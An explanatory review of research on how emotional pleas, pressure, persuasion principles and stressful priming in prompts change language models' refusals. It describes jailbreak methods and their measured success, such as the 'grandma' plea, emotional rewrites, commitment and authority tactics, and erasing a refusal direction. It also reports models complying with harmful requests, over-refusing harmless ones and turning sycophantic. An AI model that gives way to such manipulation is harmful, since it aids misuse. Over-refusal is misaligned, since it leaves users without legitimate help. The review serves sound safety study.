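# Emotional and self-efficacy manipulation in prompts and its effect on model refusals

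## What does it mean to exploit vulnerability or self-doubt in a prompt?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write responses to the text a user gives them, called a prompt. Their developers train them to help with most requests but to refuse some, such as a request for help with fraud. Prompts often contain more than a request. People write to chatbots when they are frightened, ashamed or worn out, and some people pretend to be. Researchers have begun to measure whether expressing these feelings in a prompt makes a model more or less likely to refuse, and by how much.

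An emotional framing adds feeling, need or distress to a request without changing the request itself. In principle, it could cause either of two errors. The first is harmful compliance, where a model does what a harmful request asks. Papers on attacks usually report how often this happens as the attack success rate. A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model do something it was trained for safety reasons to refuse. The second error is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request.

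### Three kinds of prompt

Work on emotional prompts often mixes together three situations that differ in who is under pressure and who stands to be hurt.

In a plea, users offer their own vulnerability as a reason to comply. Suppose a school has set up an AI maths tutor to give hints but never full solutions. A pupil writes that she has failed two tests, feels stupid and cannot face a third, and asks for the full solution. The same message could be true or a pretext, meaning a vulnerability or need she invented to get something the model would otherwise refuse.

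A prompt that puts pressure on the model stresses, belittles or praises it, without mentioning the user's feelings. For example, a user tells the model that it has got every sum wrong so far and probably cannot add a column of figures, then asks it to add one. Sometimes the emotional text comes before a request that does not refer to it, which researchers call priming.

A prompt can also instruct the model to exploit a vulnerable person. For example, a company that sells chess lessons might tell its assistant to look for beginners who doubt themselves and persuade them that they will never improve without the premium course. The instruction can be businesslike in tone. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a paper from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, includes a case of this kind, in which a user wants help increasing engagement among young, lower-income people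 who spend heavily. Refusing such a request protects someone, whereas refusing to explain fractions to the unhappy pupil would only leave her without an explanation.

Early work already mixed pleas with pressure. *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added eleven sentences, one at a time, to ordinary tasks. One is a plea that mentions the importance of the task to the user's career. Others apply pressure through encouragement, urging the model to believe in its abilities. The paper treats both as ways of acting on the model's emotions. It measures accuracy, not refusal, and the effect was small. Across six models and 24 fairly simple tasks, without worked examples in the prompt, the average sentence raised the mean score from 51.65 to 51.98. Picking the best sentence for each task afterwards gave 55.24.

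Accuracy is a poor guide to a model's other behaviour. Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, compared joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity in prompts. They found that positive wording made responses more accurate and less toxic, but also more sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy). These results do not show how the same wording affects refusals.

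### Refusal training and the pull of a plea

In pretraining, a chat model learns to predict the next word in a large body of mostly human writing. Developers then train it to follow instructions and decline certain categories of request, using examples and ratings of its responses by people or other AI systems. The part that teaches it to decline is called refusal training. Some developers also run separate filters that check the text going in and out. Refusal training changes how likely the model is to refuse given the whole prompt, rather than giving it a checklist, so anything in the prompt can affect that likelihood.

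In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early account of why safety training can fail. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe, and these goals can conflict, a problem Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. A jailbreak that exploits this problem is written so that refusing would score badly on the other goals. They tested models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and their main examples constrain the form of the response and don't appeal to pity.

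The account plausibly extends to pleas, though this is an inference. When someone writes that they are desperate and need help, raters presumably prefer a helpful response most of the time. A plea attached to a harmful request would then encourage the model to help, while refusal training encourages it to decline. Wei and colleagues also described mismatched generalisation, in which safety training covers a narrower range of text than pretraining and so can fail on unusual input. If developers wrote their safety examples in a flat tone, a tearful version of the same request might be unusual enough to cause this failure. Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) suggested in *FreakOut-LLM* that emotional arousal aggravates both problems, and found more harmful compliance after stressful priming.

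But distress is also a cue for caution. A model that has learned to be careful around people in crisis may apply that caution to requests that don't need it, and Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, found that emotional wording raised refusals of harmless requests in the two models they tested. Competing objectives explains why a plea might matter, but not whether it will raise or lower refusals.

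### Self-efficacy and learned helplessness

Papers on pressure often borrow from psychology, where self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can succeed at a task. *Self-efficacy* (Bandura, 1977) distinguishes this from the belief that an action would work. Someone may be sure that daily practice would make them a decent pianist but doubt that they could keep it up. In Bandura's theory, self-efficacy affects whether people start, how hard they try and how long they persist, provided they have the skill and some reason to act. People base it on past successes, which are especially influential, and on watching others, bodily states such as anxiety, and what other people say. Praise or scorn in a prompt corresponds only to the last of these.

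*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) recounts the 1960s experiments on dogs that led to the idea of learned helplessness. Seligman and Maier gave electric shocks to pairs of dogs. One dog in each pair could end each shock by pressing a panel, while its partner received the same shocks but could not stop them. A third group received no shocks. Later, all the dogs were given shocks they could escape by jumping a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks learned to escape, as did the dogs that had not been shocked, but the dogs that had lacked control did not. Seligman and Maier concluded that those dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. Later brain research, mostly on rats, led them to reverse this explanation. They now hold that prolonged shock causes passivity by itself, and that animals can learn that they have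 control, which suppresses the passivity.

Both ideas are analogies when applied to a language model. The dogs carried the effects of the shocks into a new setting days later, but an ordinary prompt doesn't change a model's stored parameters, so a belittling remark can affect the model only while it remains in the text the model is processing. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) adapted a human self-efficacy scale into six statements on which a model rates its own confidence from 0 to 100. Such ratings may have little to do with how a model behaves. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' questionnaire answers with human ratings of their behavior and found an average correlation of only 0.09.

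An experiment on praise and criticism shows the analogy coming apart. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, found that encouragement raised a model's self-efficacy scores and criticism lowered them. Yet GPT-3.5's mean accuracy on nine hard tasks rose from 56.6% to 60.0% with encouragement and also, to 58.5%, with criticism. If the scores stood for what Bandura had in mind, criticism ought to have hurt. (None of these tasks measured refusal.)

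*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) uses learned helplessness as a metaphor for a model that repeatedly said it could not do things it did elsewhere, and makes no claim about internal causes. Its evidence is a single 86-turn conversation. Anthropic defends a stronger use of psychological words, arguing that calling a model "desperate" can refer to a measurable internal pattern that changes its behaviour, while leaving open whether the model feels anything. This defence works only where someone has found such a pattern, and a questionnaire score does not identify one.

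### The four cells a study needs

To find out what an emotional framing does, a researcher needs to test both harmful and harmless requests, each in neutral and emotional wording. In the invented example below, a researcher writes 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests both ways, and every response either complies or refuses. The four models in the example behave identically under neutral wording.

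| Invented model | Harmful compliance, neutral → emotional | Over-refusal, neutral → emotional | Total refusals out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 → 12 | 6 → 6 | 102 → 94 |
| B | 4 → 4 | 6 → 14 | 102 → 110 |
| C | 4 → 12 | 6 → 14 | 102 → 102 |
| D | 4 → 4 | 6 → 6 | 102 → 102 |

Emotional wording could make a model comply with more harmful requests (model A), refuse more harmless ones (model B), do both (model C) or do neither (model D). A study that tested only harmful requests could not distinguish A from C, or B from D. A study that reported only the total number of refusals would find no change in C if the two effects cancelled out, even though C has both problems.

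Miao and colleagues used this design with 512 requests from four public test sets. They put a first-person emotional statement before each request and recorded the refusal rate on harmless requests and the compliance rate on harmful ones. Because each request appears with and without the statement, this is a paired test, and the results can be compared request by request as well as on average. For example, Model D's six refusals could be for the same six requests with and without the statement, or for six different ones.

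*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, shows that the same manipulation can affect one fault much more than another. In 80 matched pairs of simpler cases, added pressure turned a non-sycophantic response sycophantic in 53 pairs, and no pair changed the other way. Goal displacement, the other fault tested, changed in only two pairs, so measuring it alone would have missed most of the effect.

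The cells are harder to fill than they look. An emotional version is usually longer than a neutral one, so the neutral version needs padding to match. The added emotional sentence can also change the right answer. For example, a tourist's question about the height of a bridge is harmless, but the same question may not be if the person asking has just written of despair. Miao and colleagues had people and a GPT-4o model check that their additions did not change the level of risk, but only on a sample.

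Refusals are also hard to score. Many studies detect them by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but a kind response to an unhappy person may well open with those words and then answer in full. This method can also miss responses that fail to answer. Miao and colleagues describe one that reassures the user but never gets to the task, leaving the user without an answer even though it contains no explicit refusal.

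### Activations, directions and steering

The four cells describe a model's behaviour from the outside. Researchers with access to a model's internals also study what happens between prompt and response. As a model processes text, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, several thousand numbers mark a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a way of moving the point by raising some numbers and lowering others in fixed proportions.

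Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction closely tied to refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They repeated this at many places in the model and kept the difference that worked best on other instructions. This difference, **r**, is a vector (a list of numbers with a direction and a length). Adding **r** to an activation **x** to change the model's behaviour, which gives **x** + **r**, is an example of steering.

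They could also erase the direction. If **u** is **r** scaled to length one, the new activation is **x** − (**u** · **x**)**u**, which removes only the part of **x** along **r**. In a toy model with two numbers per word and the refusal direction along the first, erasing that direction changes an activation of (3, 4) to (0, 4), while steering by (2, 0) changes it to (5, 4).

The effects were large in all 13 open chat models tested, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction made the models comply with many harmful instructions they had refused before, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

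*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later reported distinct directions for eleven types of refusal, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. If an emotional framing simply pushed a model away from refusal, harmful compliance would rise and over-refusal would fall. Both errors rise in Model C, so its results would need another explanation.

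A plea might make a request register as less harmful, or it might weaken only the refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reviews research finding that one direction inside a model tracks whether a request is harmful and another tracks whether the model refuses it, and that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the sign of harm remains. Pleas may also work differently from pressure on the model. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes findings that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the emotion of whoever is speaking separately from that of the other party. At least in that model, a user's distress and the model's own "stress" would then affect the response by different routes.

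## Do emotional appeals make models comply with harmful requests?

In April 2023, users of the chat platform Discord used a plea about a grandmother to get its AI chatbot to explain how to make napalm and methamphetamine, according to the OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023). *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sorted 40 human persuasion techniques, including negative emotional appeals and discouragement, into a taxonomy and reported an attack success rate above 92% within ten tries on three models of the time.

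Neither case isolates the effect of emotion, because the grandmother plea also asked the chatbot to play a role, and most of the 40 techniques, such as citing an expert, don't appeal to emotion. Later experiments measured particular kinds of appeal and found increases in harmful compliance that ranged from a couple of percentage points to more than fifty, depending on the study. The largest increases come from counting a request as successful if any of many attempts worked, or from persuasion that has little to do with emotion. A single emotional appeal usually had a much smaller effect, and open desperation had very little.

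### Eleven ways of asking for the same thing

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, tested the effect of tone directly. They took 512 harmful requests from three public collections and produced versions of each in eleven styles: desperate, fearful, sad, compassionate, curious, flattering, polite, angry, threatening, scolding and passive-aggressive. For each style, they made a template version, which wrapped fixed text around the unchanged request, and a natural rewrite, in which GPT-4.1 was told to rephrase the whole request but keep its meaning. They tested sixteen models, from a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o mini and Grok 4, and had GPT-4.1 judge each response ethical or unethical.

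The biggest rise was 57 points. On requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set, the small open model Llama 3.2 3B gave unsafe responses to 7.0% of the originals and 64.5% of the natural rewrites. GPT-4o mini went from 9.0% to 28.0%, and the largest Qwen2.5 model only from 1.5% to 7.0%. Averaged over all sixteen models, the HarmBench rate was about 10% for the original wording, 20% for templates and 36% for natural rewrites. (Templates did better than rewrites for six of the sixteen models on another collection, JailbreakHub.)

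Panda and Rai suggest that safety training focuses on neutrally worded harmful requests, while models learn from ordinary human text to respond helpfully to fear or curiosity. This is close to the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described. If so, a natural rewrite would work better than a stiff template because it looks more like the everyday messages a model learned to help with.

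But in these headline percentages, a request appears to count as a success if any of its eleven versions got an unsafe response. Panda and Rai describe the rises as evidence that at least one style works, and their rates for individual styles are far lower. The table below gives the percentage of unsafe responses. Its first and last rows are averages of the sixteen models' rates.

| Wording | MultiJail | JailbreakHub | HarmBench |
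|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9 | 32.1 | 10.4 |
| Fearful | 6.9 | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Curious | 6.9 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Compassionate | 6.7 | 11.3 | 12.2 |
| Sad | 5.2 | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| Desperate | 4.0 | 11.4 | 4.7 |
| Scolding | 2.6 | 10.4 | 2.7 |
| Any of the eleven styles, natural rewrites | 28.8 | 48.7 | 36.1 |

Fearful, curious and compassionate wording increased unsafe responses the most, but on HarmBench each raised the rate by only two or three points over the original wording. The desperate style, the one that expresses helplessness, presents the user as having nobody else to turn to. It got unsafe responses less than half as often as the original wording on HarmBench, and slightly less often on MultiJail. Taken at face value, these results mean that pleading made these models more likely to refuse.

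There are reasons to be somewhat cautious about this result. Panda and Rai do not say whether the rates for single styles combine templates with rewrites. The JailbreakHub column also looks odd, since every style falls about 20 points below the original. JailbreakHub collects jailbreaks that people had already shared online, so rephrasing one in any tone may well remove whatever made it work.

Panda and Rai also report how often a style got an unsafe response when the original wording had not. For desperation, this was 2.1% on MultiJail, 2.1% on JailbreakHub and 1.6% on HarmBench. For fear, it was 5.6%, 3.0% and 9.7%. These figures leave out responses that changed from unsafe to safe. On HarmBench, fearful wording got unsafe responses 13.2% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the original wording. Subtracting the 9.7% that were new leaves 3.5% where both wordings got unsafe responses. So,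 if the figures are comparable, fearful wording also turned about 7% of responses from unsafe to safe, and the net increase was under three points. Changing the tone seems to have affected which requests got unsafe responses more than how many did.

The names of the styles can be misleading. The "compassionate" template appeals to the model's kindness and asks for support, a plea much like the desperate one, yet its HarmBench rate was more than twice as high. Because each style had only one template, the wording could matter as much as the emotion. The scolding style, which was among the least effective, pressures the model by doubting its ability instead of describing the user's feelings.

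### Stripping out the style

As a defence, Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 rewrite each styled prompt in a neutral tone before passing it to the model. This cut the average HarmBench rate for natural rewrites from 36% to 11%, close to the 10% for the original wording. GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 28.0% to 11.5%. Panda and Rai treat the drop as evidence that style caused the unsafe responses.

Part of the drop may instead come from the user having fewer distinct attempts. Eleven styled versions of a request differ from each other, but once a filter has rewritten them all in neutral prose, they are probably near-copies. The filter also seems to remove more than tone. On JailbreakHub, it brought all sixteen models below their rates for the original wording, and the average fell from 32% to about 6%.

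Panda and Rai did not test the styles or the filter on harmless requests, so their results do not show whether either one changes over-refusal. A filter of this kind would also have a drawback for sincere users. If someone wrote in real fear about a medicine they had just taken, the filter would make their message sound calm before it reached the model.

### The Wharton persuasion experiments

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study by a group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School that includes Robert Cialdini, tested his seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini. The researchers used two requests that the model often refuses: to insult the user, and to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. For each principle they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control matched for length, tone and context, and they ran every combination 1,000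 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations. Average compliance was 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasive ones.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran a more rigorous version of an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They were asked for help synthesising six regulated substances, including an opioid and a steroid. The researchers ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% when the prompt used a persuasion principle.

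| Principle | What the persuasive prompt added in 2025 | Insult, 2025 (%) | Lidocaine, 2025 (%) | Six substances, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous AI developer's backing | 32 → 72 | 5 → 95 | 25 → 35 |
| Commitment | A milder request, already granted | 19 → 100 | 1 → 100 | 47 → 83 |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 28 → 50 | 100 → 100 | 19 → 26 |
| Reciprocity | A bigger favour from the user | 12 → 23 | 85 → 92 | 24 → 31 |
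| Scarcity | A short time limit | 13 → 85 | 48 → 77 | 54 → 63 |
| Social proof | A claim that most other models complied | 90 → 96 | 1 → 18 | 57 → 76 |
| Unity | A feeling that the model is like family | 2 → 47 | 30 → 54 | 23 → 45 |

Of the seven principles, only liking and unity are emotional in the ordinary sense. Authority, commitment and social proof depend on deference, consistency and conformity, respectively. Scarcity adds urgency and reciprocity adds a debt, but neither has to express a feeling. Commitment had the largest effect in both experiments and is the least emotional, since the user just asks for something milder first. None of the principles is a plea from someone in distress, so the average effects of 16 points in 2026 and 39 points in 2025 are poor estimates of what such a plea would do.

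Liking had one of the smallest effects in 2026, at seven points. Unity had one of the largest, but the 2026 prompts tested it differently, by casting the model as a chemistry student and having the request come from the student's sister instead of a stranger. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with the steroid request from 6% to 66%. The sister, however, expresses no distress or need when she asks.

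The 2025 unity prompts come closer to a plea. In the examples from Meincke and colleagues, even the control user says that few people understand their thoughts and feelings before asking for the insult. GPT-4o mini complied with this control prompt 2% of the time, compared with 19% for the bare request that served as the control for commitment. The two prompts differ in other ways, so this is not a paired test. But the model's sample response to the control user offered sympathy for a tough time, which suggests that the confession made it more careful about being unkind. Compliance rose to 47% when the user added that the model understood them and felt like family, so the two emotional additions seem to have had opposite effects.

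*Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Meincke and Shapiro as saying that compliance plummets when newer models detect a persuasion tactic. The researchers therefore made some tactics in the 2026 experiment subtler, for example by burying a time limit in a long list of dull technical details. Meincke and colleagues report that the models sometimes identified persuasion attempts in their reasoning during testing. An open plea is harder to disguise than a time limit, so it may be less effective or backfire.

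### Jailbreaks collected from online forums

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) gathered 198 distinct jailbreak prompts from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. They altered each one in 71 ways and sent the results to nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some alterations added psychological pressure, such as emotional manipulation or a crisis. Others disguised the text, for instance in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits.

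Emotional manipulation succeeded in 4.9% of trials, the highest rate among the leading alterations from each category. Role play succeeded in 3.5%, Base64 in 2.7%, and ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, in 1.2%. Gasmi and colleagues conclude that psychological manipulation is the dominant threat to current models. Emotional manipulation succeeded nearly twice as often as Base64, but the difference was only 2.2 percentage points.

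Padding, in which Gasmi and colleagues added harmless text to the prompt, succeeded in 4.4% of trials, half a percentage point less than emotional manipulation. Since emotional manipulation normally adds text too, at most that half point can be confidently attributed to the emotion. Results also varied by model. Emotional manipulation succeeded in 11.2% of trials on Claude 4 Sonnet. Across all alterations, Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest failure rate, at 4.1%, and GPT-4.5 had the lowest, at 0.6%.

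The number of trials raises a small doubt about whether Gasmi and colleagues excluded duplicate prompts from their tests. Testing 198 prompts with 71 alterations on nine models should take 126,522 trials, but they report 199,368 and attribute the excess to retries after technical failures. That total is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and 312 is the number of prompts they had before removing duplicates. If they ran the larger set, repeated prompts carry extra weight in the averages.

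### A test on newer models

None of these experiments included the largest models of 2026. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested several of them in August 2026, but with a tactic that involves no emotion. A person using the door-in-the-face technique asks for too much, gets refused, and then asks for what they wanted all along. People are more likely to agree to the smaller request after refusing the larger one.

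Jordan wrote 60 small requests, each for an opinion about which institution in some class deserved a particular criticism. Jordan paired each with a large request for a ranking of the whole class, presented as objective fact. Nine models received each small request ten times on its own and ten times after responding to the large one. Two other models judged every response, and Jordan counted compliance only when both agreed.

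The same tactic raised compliance in some models and lowered it in others. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the small requests when asked directly and 65.8% after the large request. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.6 sol from 58.8% to 43.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 29.8% to 13.8%, even though Meincke and colleagues had found that all seven of their principles raised its compliance. Evidently, one human persuasion tactic can make a model comply more often while another makes it comply less, so neither experiment is a safe guide to how a given model will respond to a plea.

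These requests were for awkward opinions and had little potential for harm. When Jordan repeated the test with public-benchmark requests that the models had sometimes refused, none of the six models complied significantly more often, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Differences in how researchers count attempts explain much of the spread. Suppose that each of eleven styles works on 5% of requests, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works on a given request is then 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. That increase comes entirely from the extra tries, not from emotion. Panda and Rai gave the original wording one try and the styled versions eleven. It would be fairer to compare eleven emotional versions with eleven neutral paraphrases. Counting any success makes sense for a developer worried about an attacker who can keep trying,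 but it doesn't measure the effect of a single plea.

Starting rates matter too, because compliance cannot rise above 100%. In the 2025 Wharton experiment, praise had no effect on the lidocaine request, but the model already complied with the control prompt 99.9% of the time. The same model complied with the control prompt for commitment, which asked about the same drug, 0.7% of the time. Both prompts were meant to be neutral, yet their compliance rates differ by about as much as the largest effect of any persuasion principle. For the 2026 experiment, Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. This left room for an effect to show, but it also means that the 16-point average applies to borderline requests. Persuasion might have no effect on requests that a model always refuses. When they tried persuasion on GPT-4o, a larger model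 than GPT-4o mini, many of its responses were already at one extreme or the other, and compliance rose in only about half of the conversations.

Small models strongly affect some averages. Nine of the sixteen models in Panda and Rai's study have eight billion parameters or fewer, and one of them showed the 57-point rise. But how developers trained a model probably matters at least as much as its size. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters rose from 10.5% to 63.0% on HarmBench, while the much smaller Phi-4-mini rose from 1.5% to 7.0%.

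A rewrite can also change what the user is asking for. In one of Panda and Rai's examples, the fearful version of a request for a way to hurt people expressed worry about how somebody else might do so. A model could reasonably treat that as a question about prevention. Such changes can have a large effect. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models then complied every time with 263 of them. If an emotional rewrite shifts even a few requests in that direction, it will look as though the emotion persuaded the model. Templates leave the request intact, which may be one reason they had smaller effects.

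Researchers can avoid this problem by placing the emotional text before an unchanged request. Statements of distress added this way have not consistently changed responses to harmful requests, although stressful priming did raise harmful compliance in experiments by Kuznetsov and colleagues. This design still needs a good control, because Jordan found that asking a harmless factual question first lowered compliance on all nine models, from 29.3% to 10.8% for Opus 5. If a study used such a question as its neutral baseline, almost any other opening would appear to raise compliance.

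Many of the experiments were also designed to find attacks. Miao and colleagues note that earlier researchers mostly used emotional and psychological cues to try to make harmful requests succeed more often. Researchers who refine their prompts until one works will tend to report larger effects than ordinary users would produce by accident.

Finally, results depend on how a study judges compliance, and that choice can matter more than an effect of two or three points. On 400 responses that people had also labelled, Panda and Rai's GPT-4.1 judge missed an unethical response in 6.0% of cases and wrongly flagged a harmless one in 1.5%. Those checks used only the original, unstyled requests, so the judge's accuracy on responses to frightened or pleading users is unknown. Panda and Rai also told the judge to assess whether a response was harmful or offensive, which differs from whether it gave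 the user what they wanted. In 2026, Meincke and colleagues counted partial help as compliance, including responses that named the chemicals but left out quantities and temperatures. Gasmi and colleagues put partial and ambiguous responses in a separate category, which made up 44.9% of all trials. Only 2.0% of trials counted as successful jailbreaks, so reclassifying a twentieth of the responses in that category as successes would have doubled the success rate.

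## Does stressing a model or undermining its confidence change its refusals?

Users can also stress, criticise or praise the model instead of describing their own troubles. In the main experiment on stress, frightening stories led ten models to comply with roughly one more harmful request in every hundred. There is much less evidence on praise and criticism, because most researchers who tested them measured how well models solved problems or how upset they sounded, rather than refusals.

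### Frightening stories in the system prompt

Interest in stress grew out of research on bias. According to Kuznetsov and colleagues, *Inducing Anxiety in Large Language Models Can Induce Bias* (Coda-Forno et al., 2024) reported that anxiety-inducing prompts amplified models' biases, and that stronger doses had larger effects. *Assessing and Alleviating State Anxiety in Large Language Models* (Ben-Zion et al., 2025) adapted clinical training materials into vivid first-person stories meant to induce measurable anxiety in a model. Kuznetsov and colleagues tested whether the same stories also affect compliance with harmful requests.

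Five of the stories were stressful, including a combat ambush, a hurricane and a home invasion. Six were relaxing, including one set on a tropical beach. Two neutral texts, one about legislatures with two chambers and one about using a vacuum cleaner, served as controls. Like the stories, they were roughly 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Kuznetsov and colleagues used each text for priming by placing it in the system prompt, where a developer normally writes standing instructions for a chatbot. The user's message then contained only a harmful request.

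They gave ten models all 520 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, once after each text and once with no system prompt. A separate model, trained to recognise harmful compliance, classified each response using the request but not the story. It counted only clear compliance, so a vague or evasive response scored the same as a refusal.

| Text before the request | Responses | Harmful compliance | Rate |
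|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 94 | 1.81% |
| Neutral | 10,400 | 164 | 1.58% |
| Relaxing | 31,200 | 501 | 1.61% |
| Stressful | 26,000 | 679 | 2.61% |

Kuznetsov and colleagues summarise the effect as an odds ratio. The odds of harmful compliance are the number of responses that complied divided by the number that did not. These odds were 679 / 25,321, or about 0.0268, after a stressful story and 164 / 10,236, or about 0.0160, after a neutral text. The odds ratio is therefore 1.67, where 1 would mean no difference.

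The reported 65.2% relative increase sounds large because the starting rate was so low. In absolute terms, the rate rose by 1.03 percentage points, or about ten extra harmful responses per thousand. Compared with no system prompt, the rise was only 0.8 points.

Relaxing stories barely changed compliance, even though they were also vivid and written in the first person. This suggests that immersive storytelling alone does not weaken refusals. The result doesn't rule out that calming prompts could protect a model, because the compliance rate started at 1.58% and had little room to fall.

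Psychologists often map emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activating they are). The stressful stories were unpleasant and high in arousal, while the relaxing ones were pleasant and low in arousal. No story was thrilling or quietly sad, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of valence from that of arousal.

### How much the models differed

Results for individual models vary widely around the average. The percentages in this table are calculated from the differences and odds ratios that Kuznetsov and colleagues published for each model. The 95% interval is the range of odds ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

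| Model | Neutral (%) | Stressful (%) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.25 | 3.77 | 3.09 (1.73–5.54) |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.87 | 2.27 | 2.66 (1.31–5.38) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 2.21 (0.49–9.96) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 1.65 | 2.17 (1.02–4.63) |
| Command R7B | 1.83 | 3.15 | 1.75 (1.06–2.90) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.54 | 2.50 | 1.64 (0.95–2.85) |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.40 (0.29–6.75) |
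| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.44 | 8.69 | 1.38 (1.04–1.83) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.50 | 3.23 | 1.30 (0.83–2.03) |
| Phi-4 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.80 (0.15–4.37) |

Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses tripled. Together, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B account for nearly half of the extra harmful responses across all ten models. Llama had the highest rates throughout, so its rise of 2.25 percentage points is a fairly small proportional change.

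The experiment detected no effect for GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Phi-4. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly resistant to emotional manipulation. That may be true, but the data can't establish it because all three models rarely complied. Each complied with 2 of 1,040 harmful requests after the neutral texts, and with between 4 and 11 of 2,600 after the stressful ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the interval for the effect of stress runs from half the odds of complying to ten times the odds. Testing whether stress affects these models would require many more requests, or requests that they accept more often.

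Five models showed a statistically significant increase, but three of those results only just reached the usual threshold. Only Qwen3-8B's increase would remain significant after a standard correction for testing ten models. The overall pattern is more convincing than most of the individual results, because nine of the ten models changed in the same direction, which would happen only about 1% of the time if stress had no effect.

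### Is stress responsible?

Each request appeared 50 times after a stressful story (five stories on each of ten models) and 20 times after a neutral text. The main statistical test treated these 36,400 responses as independent, which they aren't, because a model that complies with a request after one story will often comply with it after another. A paired test would have measured the uncertainty better. Reusing the requests did rule out the possibility that the stressful stories happened to precede easier requests.

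The small number of stories is a bigger problem. Thousands of responses can show that these five stories raised compliance, but to conclude that stressful stories do so in general, we need to see a consistent difference between the stories and the controls. Kuznetsov and colleagues give separate results for each story for the five models with publicly available weights. Compliance in these models ranged from 3.23% to 4.19% after the short versions of the stressful stories, compared with 2.35% and 2.54% after the two neutral texts. Even if stress had no effect, the two neutral texts would have the lowest compliance rates of the seven texts about 1 time in 21, so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

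The relaxing stories make the evidence much stronger. Their short versions had rates from 1.96% to 2.73%, so all five stressful stories ranked above all eight calm texts. A random order would produce this result once in 1,287 times.

So something about the stressful stories probably raised compliance in these models, but it may not have been stress. All five stories involved danger, and several involved violence. A model that has just processed an account of an ambush might treat a request about weapons as part of the same scene. A better control would describe similar events without the fear, for example in a dry official report on a hurricane.

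Wording can also change refusals for reasons other than emotion. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added a single unrelated word associated with harm to the end of 130 prompts that eight models had answered. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model. But in one of the models, words that name a literary style lowered refusals of harmful requests by about 19 points compared with neutral words of the same length.

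If violent words in a story acted like these harm-related words, they would have made the models refuse more, and the figures would understate the effect of stress. However, Zhang and colleagues put their words in the request, and words in a separate system prompt may work differently. Their results do show that relying on only two neutral texts is risky, since a few incidental words could shift a control by more than the one-point effect under study.

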